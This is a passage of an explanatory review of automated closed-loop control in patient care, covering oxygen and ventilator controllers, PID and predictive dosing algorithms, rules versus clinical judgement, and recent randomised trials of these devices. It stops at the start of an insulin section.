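# Automation and human judgement in patient care: where machine precision prevents harm, where it does not, and how people stay in charge

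## How caregivers and machines each keep a patient within safe limits

Automation in patient care means using devices to do some of the work of watching a patient and adjusting treatment. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, trace one branch of it to the 1970s, when engineers built automatic controllers for drugs that lower dangerously high blood pressure. Similar devices now adjust oxygen, insulin, anaesthetics, ventilators and body temperature. Blood oxygen, blood sugar and blood pressure change continually, and a patient can come to harm if they stay too high or too low. A device can check them every second, while caregivers (nurses, doctors, therapists, care-home workers or relatives) can check only now and then. More frequent checking does not by itself mean that patients recover better.

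On the night after a bowel operation, a patient on an ordinary surgical ward may be breathing extra oxygen through a tube at the nose. Every four hours a nurse wakes the patient, clips a pulse oximeter to a finger, writes down the reading and turns up the oxygen if it is low. The oximeter is a light sensor that estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. In *Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent*, Sun, Sessler and colleagues (2015) recorded what happens between such checks by leaving oximeters running for up to 48 hours on surgical patients at two hospitals, without showing ward staff the readings. Of 833 patients with usable recordings, 37% had at least one spell of an hour or more with oxygen below 90%. At the hospital where the team could compare the recordings with the nurses' charts, the nurses had missed 90% of these spells. One patient spent 2,026 minutes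 below 90%, an average of 36 minutes in every hour, yet the lowest of the twelve charted readings was 92%.

Infrequent checks explain only part of this. A nurse's visit also wakes the patient, who then breathes more deeply, so the oxygen level rises for about as long as the nurse is there. Sun and colleagues suspected this effect, and added that some nurses coach a patient with a poor reading to take deep breaths and then record the better reading. Their own estimates of low oxygen may be somewhat high, because the monitor weighed 33 kilograms and the patients who unplugged themselves from it were probably healthier.

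### The steps of the task, and who does each

Managing that patient's oxygen involves six steps: choosing the target, measuring, deciding on a change, making it, checking the effect, and noticing whatever the oximeter does not measure.

The target is usually a range of readings, and the right range depends on the patient. *Blood gas analysis*, a clinical review, gives an oxygen saturation of 88–92% for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), because in some of them too much oxygen lets carbon dioxide build up. A trial of automatic oxygen in people with the same disease used 90–94%, and clinicians cannot tell from a sensor reading which range is right.

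Devices differ in how many of the six steps they take over. A prompt, such as a reminder, alarm or risk score, only tells a person to act. A closed loop measures the patient, works out a change in treatment and makes it without human input. A hybrid closed loop also adjusts treatment but needs some human input. For example, many insulin pumps adjust the background dose automatically but need the wearer to enter meals.

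| Step | Manual care | Prompt | Hybrid closed loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Person | Person | Person | Person, as a rule |
| Measure | Person, at intervals | Device | Device | Device |
| Decide on a change | Person | Person, after an alert | Device, with facts a person enters | Device |
| Make the change | Person | Person | Device, with some doses a person starts | Device |
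| Check the effect | Person, at the next visit | Device measures, person judges | Device | Device |
| Notice what nobody measured | Person | Person | Person | Person |

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, divides a closed loop into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator (the pump or gas valve that delivers the treatment). The guidance also allows for devices that work out the target themselves, and recommends that manufacturers declare this feature. The table includes the words "as a rule" because of these devices.

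A system can automate one part of care and leave another to people, so the single scale often used, from fully manual to fully automatic, describes it poorly. The wrist monitor that Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) tested on two American wards, in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, recorded vital signs every 15 seconds and sent alerts to the nurses' phones, so measurement was highly automatic while treatment was entirely manual. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also points out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, adds questions about authority: who sets the goals, who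 approves risky actions, who can override the system (stop it or change what it is doing) and who answers for the result.

Automated oxygen control can hide a patient's deterioration by keeping the reading steady. Suppose the surgical patient develops pneumonia overnight. Under manual care, a falling reading or the need to keep turning up the oxygen would alert the nurse. A closed-loop system raises the oxygen automatically, and the reading stays at 93% all night. The FDA describes this hazard and recommends that devices display how much treatment they are delivering now and how much they delivered earlier. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* raises the same concern about newborns, for whom it could delay more urgent treatment. The FDA also asks manufacturers to state where their device uses one measurement but ordinary care relies on an assessment of the whole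 patient.

### How much the checking interval matters

A simple model gives a feel for what frequent checking can achieve. Suppose that drifts out of range begin at random, on average *m* hours after the last correction, and that a check every *T* hours finds any drift and corrects it fully and at once. Within each interval the patient stays in range until a drift begins or the interval ends, whichever comes sooner, and the average length of that safe stretch is m(1 − e^(−T/m)). Dividing by *T* gives the share of time in range, so:

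share of time out of range = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

With *m* set at 8 hours, an invented figure, the results are:

| Time between checks | Share of time out of range | Out of range per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 21% | 5.1 hours |
| 1 hour | 6% | 1.4 hours |
| 15 minutes | 1.5% | 22 minutes |
| 1 minute | 0.1% | 1.5 minutes |

When *T* is much shorter than *m*, the formula comes close to T/2m, because a drift then begins, on average, about halfway between two checks. Halving the interval then roughly halves the time out of range, but the absolute gains shrink as checks become more frequent. Going from four-hourly to hourly checks cuts this imaginary patient's time out of range by about 3.7 hours a day, and going from hourly checks to one every minute cuts it by a further 1.4 hours.

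*Products, Performance, and Technological Development of Ambulatory Oxygen Therapy Devices* describes a closed-loop device for people with COPD that resets the oxygen flow every second, using the average of the last 15 seconds of readings. It makes 14,400 adjustments in the four hours between ward checks. In a small hospital trial reported in *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring*, the same device kept patients inside the target range 85% of the time, compared with 47% for manual adjustment.

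Those trial figures are far from the model's 0.1%, and the model's simplifications help explain why. It leaves out sensor faults, drifts that correct themselves, and nurses who glance at a patient while passing the bed. It assumes that a check always finds the drift, which the sleeping patient in Sun and colleagues' account contradicts. It counts a minute at 89% the same as a minute at 70%. It also assumes that corrections never overshoot, although one that does can start the next drift.

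The table's biggest omission is the delay before treatment works. If the treatment takes five minutes to work, the same patient with checks every minute spends about 1% of the time out of range, ten times the figure in the table. If it takes an hour, the share rises to about 11%. Past a certain point, then, measuring more often helps very little, and good control depends on how well the caregiver or machine allows for treatment that has not yet taken effect.

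### From a measurement to a dose

A control algorithm is the rule that turns measurements into treatment. The simplest kind switches treatment on or off. Felippe and colleagues describe an early system for women having caesarean sections. It pumped phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the vessels, whenever systolic pressure fell below the patient's baseline, and stopped when pressure rose above it. As with a household thermostat, this makes the value swing back and forth around the threshold. Later systems scaled the dose to how far pressure was from the target. One ran its pump at 30 millilitres an hour when pressure was on target, raised the rate to 60 as pressure fell to 10% below, and reduced it to zero at 10% above.

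The standard refinement is the proportional-integral-derivative rule, or PID:

u = Kp·e + Ki·(sum of e over time) + Kd·(rate of change of e)

Here *u* is the treatment to deliver and *e* is the error, the gap between target and measurement. For oxygen, which raises the reading, *e* is target minus measurement; for insulin, which lowers blood sugar, it is measurement minus target. The three *K*s are fixed numbers that set each term's weight.

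In a made-up example, the patient's target is 92%, and the reading is 90% and falling by half a point a minute. The error has averaged one point over the past ten minutes, so its sum is 10. With Kp = 0.5, Ki = 0.05 and Kd = 1, the rule gives a flow of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 litres a minute.

The proportional term responds to the present error. Used alone, it lets the reading settle a little below the 92% target, because at the target the error is zero and the term supplies no oxygen, though the patient still needs some. The integral term corrects this by adding up past errors. It keeps its total after the error has gone, which supplies the steady background flow that this particular patient needs. The derivative term responds to the direction in which the reading is moving, adding oxygen while it drops fast and easing off as it climbs back, which limits overshoot.

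The integral and derivative terms can each lead to the wrong dose. If the pump is already at its maximum, or the sensor has come loose, errors keep adding to the sum, and the inflated total then keeps the dose high after the patient has recovered. Engineers call this integral windup and prevent it by freezing or capping the sum. The derivative term is sensitive to noise, since a twitching finger can produce the same signal as a sudden fall in blood pressure. Felippe and colleagues describe a working two-drug system for blood pressure that designers modified to speed up or slow down its injections depending on whether pressure was rising or falling. Its typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1% because the readings from its finger cuff were too noisy for this rule to work well.

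Someone also has to choose the *K*s. *Automatic Blood Pressure Control in an Animal Model* (2026), a conference abstract, describes eight trials in which a PID controller gave an anaesthetised pig clevidipine, a fast-acting drug that lowers blood pressure. Engineers refined the controller's settings between trials. Pressure settled within 5 mmHg of the target in 3.4 minutes on average and overshot by 3.5 mmHg. This is good control, but it was achieved in only one animal, with a fast-acting drug and engineers available to retune the controller.

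### Slow drugs, dose limits and prediction

Insulin is much harder to control because it seeps into the blood over hours after being injected under the skin. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) takes a curve for this action from an open-source dosing program and sets it to peak at 55 minutes and last 240 minutes. By its formula, about 12% of a dose has acted after half an hour and 36% after an hour. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that closed-loop systems adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes. At the faster rate, a pump makes twelve decisions in the first hour, and at the end of that hour nearly two-thirds of the first dose has yet to act. Blood sugar stays high throughout, so a plain PID rule keeps adding insulin, and then the doses take effect together and blood sugar falls too far. People make the same mistake when they inject again because the first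 dose seems not to be working.

The usual defence is to keep estimating how much insulin is still active in the body (insulin on board) and limit new doses accordingly. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* uses a PID rule that subtracts an amount proportional to the estimated insulin in the blood. *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) instead lowers the ceiling on background insulin as insulin on board rises, and assumes that a dose fades at a constant rate over six hours. The FDA recommends considering such limits for any drug, along with caps on the dose and on how quickly it can change.

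A controller has to assume how long a dose of insulin lasts. Two hours after an injection, the four-hour curve leaves about a quarter of the dose still to act, while the six-hour line leaves two-thirds. A controller with the longer setting therefore withholds far more insulin, which protects against low blood sugar but means the patient's blood sugar is too high more of the time.

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* also points out that a PID rule, even with a brake on it, can respond only after blood sugar has left the target, which is late when the patient has just eaten. Model predictive control instead forecasts blood sugar, using a mathematical model of how the patient's blood sugar responds to insulin. At each step, the controller uses the model to predict the results of many possible sequences of doses, gives each sequence a penalty score, and picks the one with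 the lowest score. It delivers only the first dose in that sequence, then takes a new reading and begins again.

*Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) gives a concrete version. It looks 120 minutes ahead in eight steps, and its cost is, in essence:

cost = q·(sum of squared gaps between predicted sugar and target) + r·(sum of squared gaps between dose and usual background dose)

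Because errors are squared, a gap of 40 is penalized sixteen times as heavily as a gap of 10. The second part discourages wild dosing, and the ratio of *r* to *q* (10 to 1 in this design) sets the balance between holding the target and leaving the pump alone. The target is 110 mg/dL by day and 125 at night, because low blood sugar is more dangerous in someone asleep. The controller discards all but the first dose because a two-hour forecast is never quite right, and each new reading lets it correct the error before it grows.

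The method depends on an accurate model of the patient. A fever or an afternoon of gardening changes how a person responds to insulin, and a controller whose model doesn't account for the change will calculate doses based on the patient's earlier response.

Other controllers use written rules instead of equations like these. Fuzzy-logic insulin systems encode the reasoning of experienced diabetes specialists. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* describes rule-based oxygen controllers for newborns, along with PID designs and others that adapt to the infant. The FDA cautions that if a clinical study tested a dosing table with one adjustment an hour, a machine that applies the same table every minute is giving a treatment the study never tested.

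### Rules and judgement

Since 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, psychologists have argued about whether a specialist or a rule containing the specialist's reasoning does better. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a view. In mechanical prediction, a formula combines the facts.

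A formula usually predicts at least as well as a clinician. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that research since 1954 had overwhelmingly agreed with the few studies available to him then. The average advantage is modest, but a formula also gives the same answer at four in the morning as at noon. Felippe and colleagues argue that automated dosing could bring less experienced staff close to the results of expert anaesthetists.

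The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* summarises an exception Meehl allowed to following a formula's prediction. Suppose a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician can safely ignore the prediction because the formula doesn't include that fact. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have a fact so clear, and therefore should rarely overrule a valid formula.

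Bedside care may well produce more "broken-leg" cases than psychotherapy does, where a caregiver knows a definite, decisive fact that the formula lacks. A nurse can see that the oxygen tube has slipped off, or that the patient vomited the meal for which the pump has just delivered insulin. No oximeter or glucose sensor detects these facts. By contrast, a vague sense that the patient needs a slightly higher dose is the kind of judgement that formulas outperformed in the research. But that research compared ways of combining facts that somebody had already collected, mostly to make a single prediction, whereas treatment gives a caregiver repeated chances to see an error and look for its cause. The findings therefore support leaving the arithmetic of a dose to a rule, but they don't settle who should watch for the slipped tube.

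### Whether a well-held target helps the patient

Most trials of closed loops report time in range, the share of the observed time that a measurement spends inside its target range. Time in range is a surrogate endpoint, a measure researchers use in place of a patient outcome because they think it predicts one. Patient outcomes are things that matter to the patient directly, such as death, disability, pain and days in hospital, rather than measurements such as an oxygen reading of 91%.

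*Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen* (Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues, 2019) sets out a trial of automatic oxygen control in infants born before 28 weeks. Short studies had already shown that automatic control kept infants' oxygen levels in the target range for longer. The trial was designed to test whether this improvement also reduces death and serious damage to the eyes, lungs and bowel. A computer assigns each infant at random to automatic or manual control, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Nurses and parents can see which machine is running, so they cannot be blinded to the treatment. But the specialists who examine the infants' eyes and those who test the children's development at two years do not know which group a child was in, so their expectations cannot bias the results.

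To set the trial's size, the team assumed that automatic control would cut severe swings in oxygen by 25–50%, and that such swings cause 25–50% of the bad outcomes. Multiplying the low figures gives a reduction in bad outcomes of about 6%, and multiplying the high ones gives 25%. The team planned for 12.5%, a fall from 50% of infants with a bad outcome to about 44%. An 80% chance of detecting that fall required 1,110 infants in each group, and an effect half as large would require roughly four times as many. Even if both assumptions are right, a large gain in the stand-in measure can produce only a small gain for patients, which takes a very large trial to detect. A trial of a few dozen patients can show more time in the target range but has almost no chance of showing fewer deaths.

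In Khanna and colleagues' trial, two surgical wards alternated about every four weeks between ordinary four-hourly checks and the same checks plus continuous monitoring with alerts. Every patient wore the monitor, but during the ordinary periods staff could not see its readings, and only extreme values set off an alarm. Among the 798 higher-risk patients in the analysis, the median time with oxygen below 90% was 71 minutes over two days with alerts and 104 minutes without. After adjustment for differences between the patients, low-oxygen time was 14% lower with alerts (ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.95).

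A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated trials. In practice, it is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The whole interval for low oxygen lies below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

Twenty-one patients went to intensive care from the group with alerts and 31 from the group without, a ratio of 0.69, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.17. The data are compatible with anything from 59% fewer transfers to 17% more, so they neither establish nor rule out an effect of the alerts. Four patients died in one group and seven in the other, far too few to support a conclusion.

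There are also reasons to be cautious about the positive finding. The statistical adjustment included transfer to intensive care and death in hospital. Both happen after monitoring begins and might be affected by it, and trial statisticians generally avoid adjusting for such events. Nearly the same share of patients in each group started new oxygen treatment, 55% and 54%. If the alerts did shorten the spells of low oxygen, the nurses presumably did something else, such as waking patients or sitting them up, but they documented their bedside responses too poorly for Khanna and colleagues to find out.

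## Oxygen and mechanical ventilation

The alerts in Khanna and colleagues' trial helped only if a nurse came to the bed and did something about the patient's oxygen, whereas a closed-loop device makes the change itself. Three large randomised trials of such devices were published in 2026, covering adults on ordinary hospital oxygen, extremely premature infants, and adults on ventilators. None showed a gain in patient outcomes, but some rule out a gain much more firmly than others.

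Too little oxygen in the blood starves the organs, but too much can also do damage. *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* describes how this happens in adults. Excess oxygen produces free radicals, reactive molecules that can injure the lining of blood vessels, and it can make poorly ventilated parts of the lung collapse. Nitrogen normally helps to hold the air sacs open because the blood barely absorbs it, whereas pure oxygen passes into the blood and leaves them empty. In extremely premature infants, Maiwald and colleagues link both too little and too much oxygen with death, organ damage and impaired development. Hospital staff tend to guard only against too little. As epocrates' *AI titration cut hospital oxygen overshoot by two-thirds* (2026) points out, turning oxygen up is urgent, while turning it down waits for the next check, and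 no alarm sounds in the meantime.

The devices in the three trials adjust different settings. The ward device changes the flow of oxygen through a nasal tube or mask, between 0 and 15 litres a minute. The infants' ventilators change the share of oxygen in the gas the infant breathes (21% in ordinary air). The adult ventilator changes that share too, along with the size, rate and pressure of the breaths.

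### Adults on ordinary hospital oxygen

Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* describes SAVE-O2 AI, a trial of 300 adults at four US hospitals. The patients had a lung illness, an injury, burns or a condition needing urgent surgical care, and were receiving 1 to 10 litres of extra oxygen a minute. For up to 72 hours, a closed-loop device, the O2matic PRO100, adjusted the oxygen for 152 patients, while staff adjusted it manually for the other 148. Every patient wore two pulse oximeters, usually one on each hand, of which one belonged to the device and the other to the hospital. In the manual group, the device only recorded.

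Staff aimed for the same 93% as the device, with 90–96% as the acceptable range. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026), an appraisal of the trial, staff typically checked patients on manual oxygen control every one or two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on the wards.

Patients on the device spent 85% of the observed time in range, against 63% with manual care. After adjustment for hospital and reason for admission, the difference was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 25). Most of this came from less excess oxygen. Time with oxygen saturation above 96% was 9% with the device and 29% with manual care, while time below 88% was 2.0% and 3.6%. Over the median 42 hours of treatment, the adjusted differences amount to about seven and a half hours less above the range (18 points)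 and about 33 minutes less below it (1.3 points).

Doctors disagree about how much those seven and a half hours matter. epocrates cites trials in which acutely ill adults given a higher oxygen target died in hospital more often than those given a lower one. Critical Care Reviews cites three large trials in which lower oxygen exposure did not clearly reduce deaths among ventilated patients. All of these trials compared one target with another and did not test how closely to hold a single target. An oximeter gives little idea of how large an excess is, because haemoglobin is nearly full at 97% and the reading can hardly rise further however much more oxygen dissolves in the blood.

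The size of the gain also depends on which oximeter measured it. It was 28 points by the device's own sensor and 14 by the hospital's, and the main result of 21 combines both. Two oximeters on one patient can disagree by a few points, and the trial team had set the device to hold its own reading between 92% and 94%. If the hospital's oximeter reads four points higher, the device will keep the patient at 96–98% on the hospital's monitor, which is partly out of range. The hospital's sensor therefore gives the more independent test of the device. It may slightly understate the gain, since nurses in the manual group presumably worked from the hospital's monitor, but even by that sensor the interval runs from 9 to 18 points, a clear improvement.

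Patient outcomes barely differed. Fourteen patients on the device and eleven on manual care later needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilator. Four patients on the device and five on manual care died, but the interval for the death ratio runs from 0.22 to 4.84, so the trial provides almost no information about the device's effect on survival. Half the patients were breathing room air after 1.05 days with the device and 1.15 days without it. Staff reported no serious adverse events, though one patient had a nosebleed after a poor sensor signal drove the flow to its maximum, and another stopped using the device because of anxiety.

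The trial also had few bad outcomes to prevent. The team screened 2,663 patients and left out 1,455 who were about to stop oxygen and 252 who were about to need stronger support. The remaining patients were fairly stable, and only a quarter were in intensive care.

### Extremely premature infants

An effect on outcomes is more likely to show up in premature infants, because complications are common and manual control of oxygen is difficult. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* cites studies in which staff kept infants' oxygen saturation in the target range only 16–64% of the time. It also cites a meta-analysis of 13 trials in which automatic control did better, but the trials included only 343 infants in total.

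*Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports FiO2-C, the much larger trial that Maiwald and colleagues had planned. The team aimed to enrol 2,340 infants in about 75 centres but stopped early because recruitment was poor. Between 2018 and 2023 it enrolled 1,082 infants, born at 23 to 27 weeks, in 32 units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Nurses adjusted oxygen by hand in both groups, so the trial compared manual control alone with manual control plus automatic control.

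The main outcome was death or any of three complications: severe retinopathy (abnormal growth of blood vessels in the eye, which can cause blindness), bronchopulmonary dysplasia (a chronic lung disease) and necrotising enterocolitis (in which part of the bowel becomes inflamed and can die).

| Outcome | Automatic plus manual control | Manual control only |
|---|---|---|
| Death or any of the three complications | 39% | 41% |
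| Death | 9% | 9% |
| Severe retinopathy | 18% | 19% |
| Bronchopulmonary dysplasia | 21% | 23% |
| Necrotising enterocolitis | 5% | 7% |

In relative terms, the combined outcome was 6.5% less common with automatic control. That is close to the 6% reduction implied by Maiwald and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, but chance could easily produce a difference this size. The odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other) was 0.90, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.24.

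Applied to the manual group's 41%, that interval runs from about 31% to about 47%. The team had planned to detect a fall of one-eighth, which here would mean a rate of about 36%, well inside the interval. The trial found no benefit, but its data don't rule out a fall of that size. Franz and colleagues' conclusion that automatic control "did not improve neonatal clinical outcomes" is therefore firmer than their data allow.

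The same caution applies to harm. Franz and colleagues suggest that long-term use of automatic control to relieve staff might be considered safe. Serious adverse events were about equally common with automatic control (197) and without it (192), and four software incidents caused no apparent injury. But the upper end of the interval allows for five or six more infants per hundred having a bad outcome.

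Damage from poor oxygen control may also appear only later. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* lists death or impaired development at two years of age as a second main outcome. So far there is little evidence on how automatic control affects development. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* cites one hospital unit that compared children born before and after it introduced automatic control and found no significant difference at two years. This comparison can't separate the device's effect from the effects of anything else the unit changed over the same period.

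### How a ventilator chooses its settings

A ventilator keeps people alive but can injure them. Large breaths overstretch the lungs, too little pressure lets the air sacs collapse, and the breathing muscles weaken when the machine does all their work. Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, argue that settings are often not ideal because patients' conditions change faster than staff can respond. Their paper is the protocol for ACTiVE, a trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical.

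A caregiver first enters the patient's sex and height, which the ventilator uses to estimate a suitable breath size. The caregiver then selects any special condition, such as a brain injury, and sets target ranges for blood oxygen and for carbon dioxide in the exhaled breath. After that, the ventilator makes two sets of adjustments.

To control carbon dioxide, the ventilator changes how much air the patient breathes each minute. It divides that air into breaths using formulas that minimise the work of breathing, according to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial. Suppose 150 ml of every breath stays in the windpipe and larger airways, where no gas exchange takes place, and the patient needs 4.2 litres of fresh air a minute to reach the air sacs. Twelve breaths of 500 ml achieve this (12 × 350 ml), and so do 28 breaths of 300 ml (28 × 150 ml). The large breaths stretch the lungs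 more, but the small ones require moving 8.4 litres a minute instead of 6, because more of the air never reaches the air sacs. The ventilator looks for the combination that takes the least work and recalculates it as the patient's condition changes.

An automated ventilator controls oxygen by adjusting the share of oxygen in the gas and the pressure that remains in the lungs at the end of each breath, which keeps the air sacs open. The target saturation depends on the illness. It is 88–94% for severe lung inflammation, for example, but 95–99% for brain injury. Staff set the pressure by hand for patients who have a brain injury or whose carbon dioxide is always high.

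Staff also have to check the ventilator's breath carbon dioxide reading, one of its main inputs, because it is an imperfect guide to carbon dioxide in the blood. A related protocol for heart-surgery patients, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, has staff shift the target when a blood test differs from the breath reading by 5 mmHg or more.

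Weaning gradually returns the work of breathing to the patient. The ventilator reduces its support step by step and lets carbon dioxide rise slightly, which stimulates the urge to breathe. After five or more spontaneous breaths in a row, it adapts its support to the patient's own breathing. If breathing becomes too weak or oxygen falls, it restores the previous level of support. It can also run a test of about 30 minutes on minimal support and stop the test if the patient struggles. A clinician still decides whether to remove the breathing tube, based partly on whether the patient is awake and can cough.

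### Adults on ventilators

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which Sinnige and colleagues ran in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. They randomly assigned patients to automatic or conventional ventilation within an hour of starting ventilation. There was no time to obtain consent first, so they asked for it afterwards. They randomised 1,514 people but could analyse only 1,201, because consent was missing for about a fifth of each group. In the conventional group, staff followed written rules for protecting the lungs and checked at least three times a day whether the patient could take over more of the breathing.

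The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days out of the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Anyone who died in that period scored zero. The median was 16.7 days with automatic ventilation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, and the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.77 to 1.06).

The Bottom Line also reports that 37.2% of the automatic group and 36.5% of the conventional group had died by day 28. Survivors spent 3.3 days on the ventilator in the automatic group and 2.6 days in the conventional group, with an interval for the difference from zero to 1.4 days longer in the automatic group. The automatic mode is therefore unlikely to have shortened survivors' time on the ventilator in these hospitals. This makes ACTiVE stronger evidence against a benefit than the two oxygen trials are.

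Ventilation did appear to be better controlled. Sinnige and colleagues sorted it into zones by quality, and the odds of being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high with the automatic mode. But they had enough data for only 13% of patients, and these were not a random sample, because Botta and colleagues had restricted this measurement to centres that could download the data from their ventilators.

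Severe low oxygen affected 16.0% of patients in the automatic group and 21.1% in the conventional group. Fewer patients in the automatic group also needed rescue treatment, mainly being turned onto their front. Neither difference remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested. Without such a correction, testing twenty outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, produces one false positive on average. The differences are a reason to run another trial, but they do not establish a benefit.

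### Whether the comparison was too hard on the machines

Supporters of automation can reply, with some justification, that the trials compared it with unusually good manual care. In SAVE-O2 AI, researchers reminded staff of the target at least once a day, and every patient had continuous monitoring. epocrates reports that manual care reached the target 63% of the time, compared with 40–50% in earlier studies. The Bottom Line says that ACTiVE's conventional group received expert care from clinicians with an interest in ventilation, and suggests that automation might help more where staff and expertise are scarce.

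If the reply is right, automatic control should help most where manual control is worst. Several trials of automatic oxygen control allow a rough check. *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring* covers the small COPD trial in which the device nearly doubled time in range. *Automated Oxygen Titration With Noninvasive Respiratory Support in Acute In-Patient Care* (Kirton, Eathorne and colleagues, 2025) studied hospital patients, most of whom had high-flow oxygen through the nose. Critical Care Reviews cites a 2026 trial of high-flow oxygen in an emergency department. *Automated control of inspired oxygen in mechanically ventilated trauma and acute care* (2026) compared automatic control with manual care under a written protocol in 195 patients on ventilators.

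| Patients | Time in range, manual | Time in range, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| COPD flare-ups | 47% | 85% |
| SAVE-O2 AI | 63% | 85% |
| Mostly high-flow oxygen, in hospital | 76% | 91% |
| High-flow oxygen, emergency department | 90% | 96% |
| Injury or surgery, on ventilators | 37% | 30% |

In the first four rows, the machine's advantage shrinks as manual care improves, as predicted in the reply. In the last row, manual control was the poorest of all, yet the machine did no better. That trial's target, 92–96%, was narrower than SAVE-O2 AI's, and oxygen levels may be harder to control in patients on ventilators, whatever the method. The machine did reduce the share of patients whose oxygen saturation ever fell below 88%, from 38% to 22%. Automation therefore won't necessarily hold the target better where manual results are poor, but it may still prevent the worst readings.

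All of this evidence concerns time in range, and the reply has less support for patient outcomes. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* summarises an earlier review of 21 trials with 1,676 patients, in which automatic weaning shortened ventilation but had no strong effect on deaths. NEJM Clinician notes that most studies in a previous meta-analysis of such systems were small or came from units where practice varied. Automation may help where routine care is uneven, but small trials also tend to exaggerate benefits. We cannot tell from ACTiVE which explanation is right, because it included no poorly staffed units.

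A thinly staffed hospital would also find it harder to provide the backup these trials relied on. The PRO100's alarm sounded only in the patient's room, so the hospital's own oximeter stayed connected to central monitoring. The device needs mains power, and its battery lasts up to three hours. Nurses on the trial wards had four or five patients each. A ward with one nurse for twenty patients might gain more from automatic oxygen, but the nurse would be less likely to hear the alarm.

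Such a ward might also get some of the benefit more cheaply by using reminders. Manual care achieved 63% in SAVE-O2 AI, 13 to 23 points higher than in the earlier studies, and epocrates attributes part of that difference to the reminders. Comparisons between studies are crude, but the difference is about as large as the 14 points the device added, as measured by the hospital's sensor.

### Staff workload

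A machine that didn't change patient outcomes could still be worth having if it saved nurses' time. Most of the evidence on this is counts of how often staff changed a setting. Goossen, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, reviewed 51 trials of automatic ventilation and found fewer manual changes with several of the systems. In one trial, staff also spent less time at the ventilator. But Goossen and colleagues concluded that no study had examined workload in enough detail.

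The evidence for oxygen devices is similar. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, a systematic review, found seven studies of staff workload and could pool four of them. Those four suggested a reduction in workload, though their results varied widely.

SAVE-O2 AI adds little evidence on workload, because the team did not measure nursing time. The university's announcement, *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026), reports a lighter workload and fewer manual adjustments, but leaves changes in workload to future research. The number of adjustments is also unclear, because Critical Care Reviews found that the paper's main text and a supplementary table assign the daily numbers of larger flow changes to opposite groups.

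Automation that lets staff adjust settings less often does not necessarily save work, since someone must still answer alarms and check the sensor. In *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, staff adjusted the automatic ventilator less often, but its oxygen alarms sounded more often and for longer, and patients' oxygen was no better controlled. *Closed–loop oxygen control improves oxygenation in pediatric patients under high–flow nasal oxygen*, a trial in children, found fewer adjustments and fewer alarms. Whether automation saves work may therefore depend on the device and on how staff set its alarm limits. A hospital would need to time its nurses with and without the machine to find out.

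## Insulin

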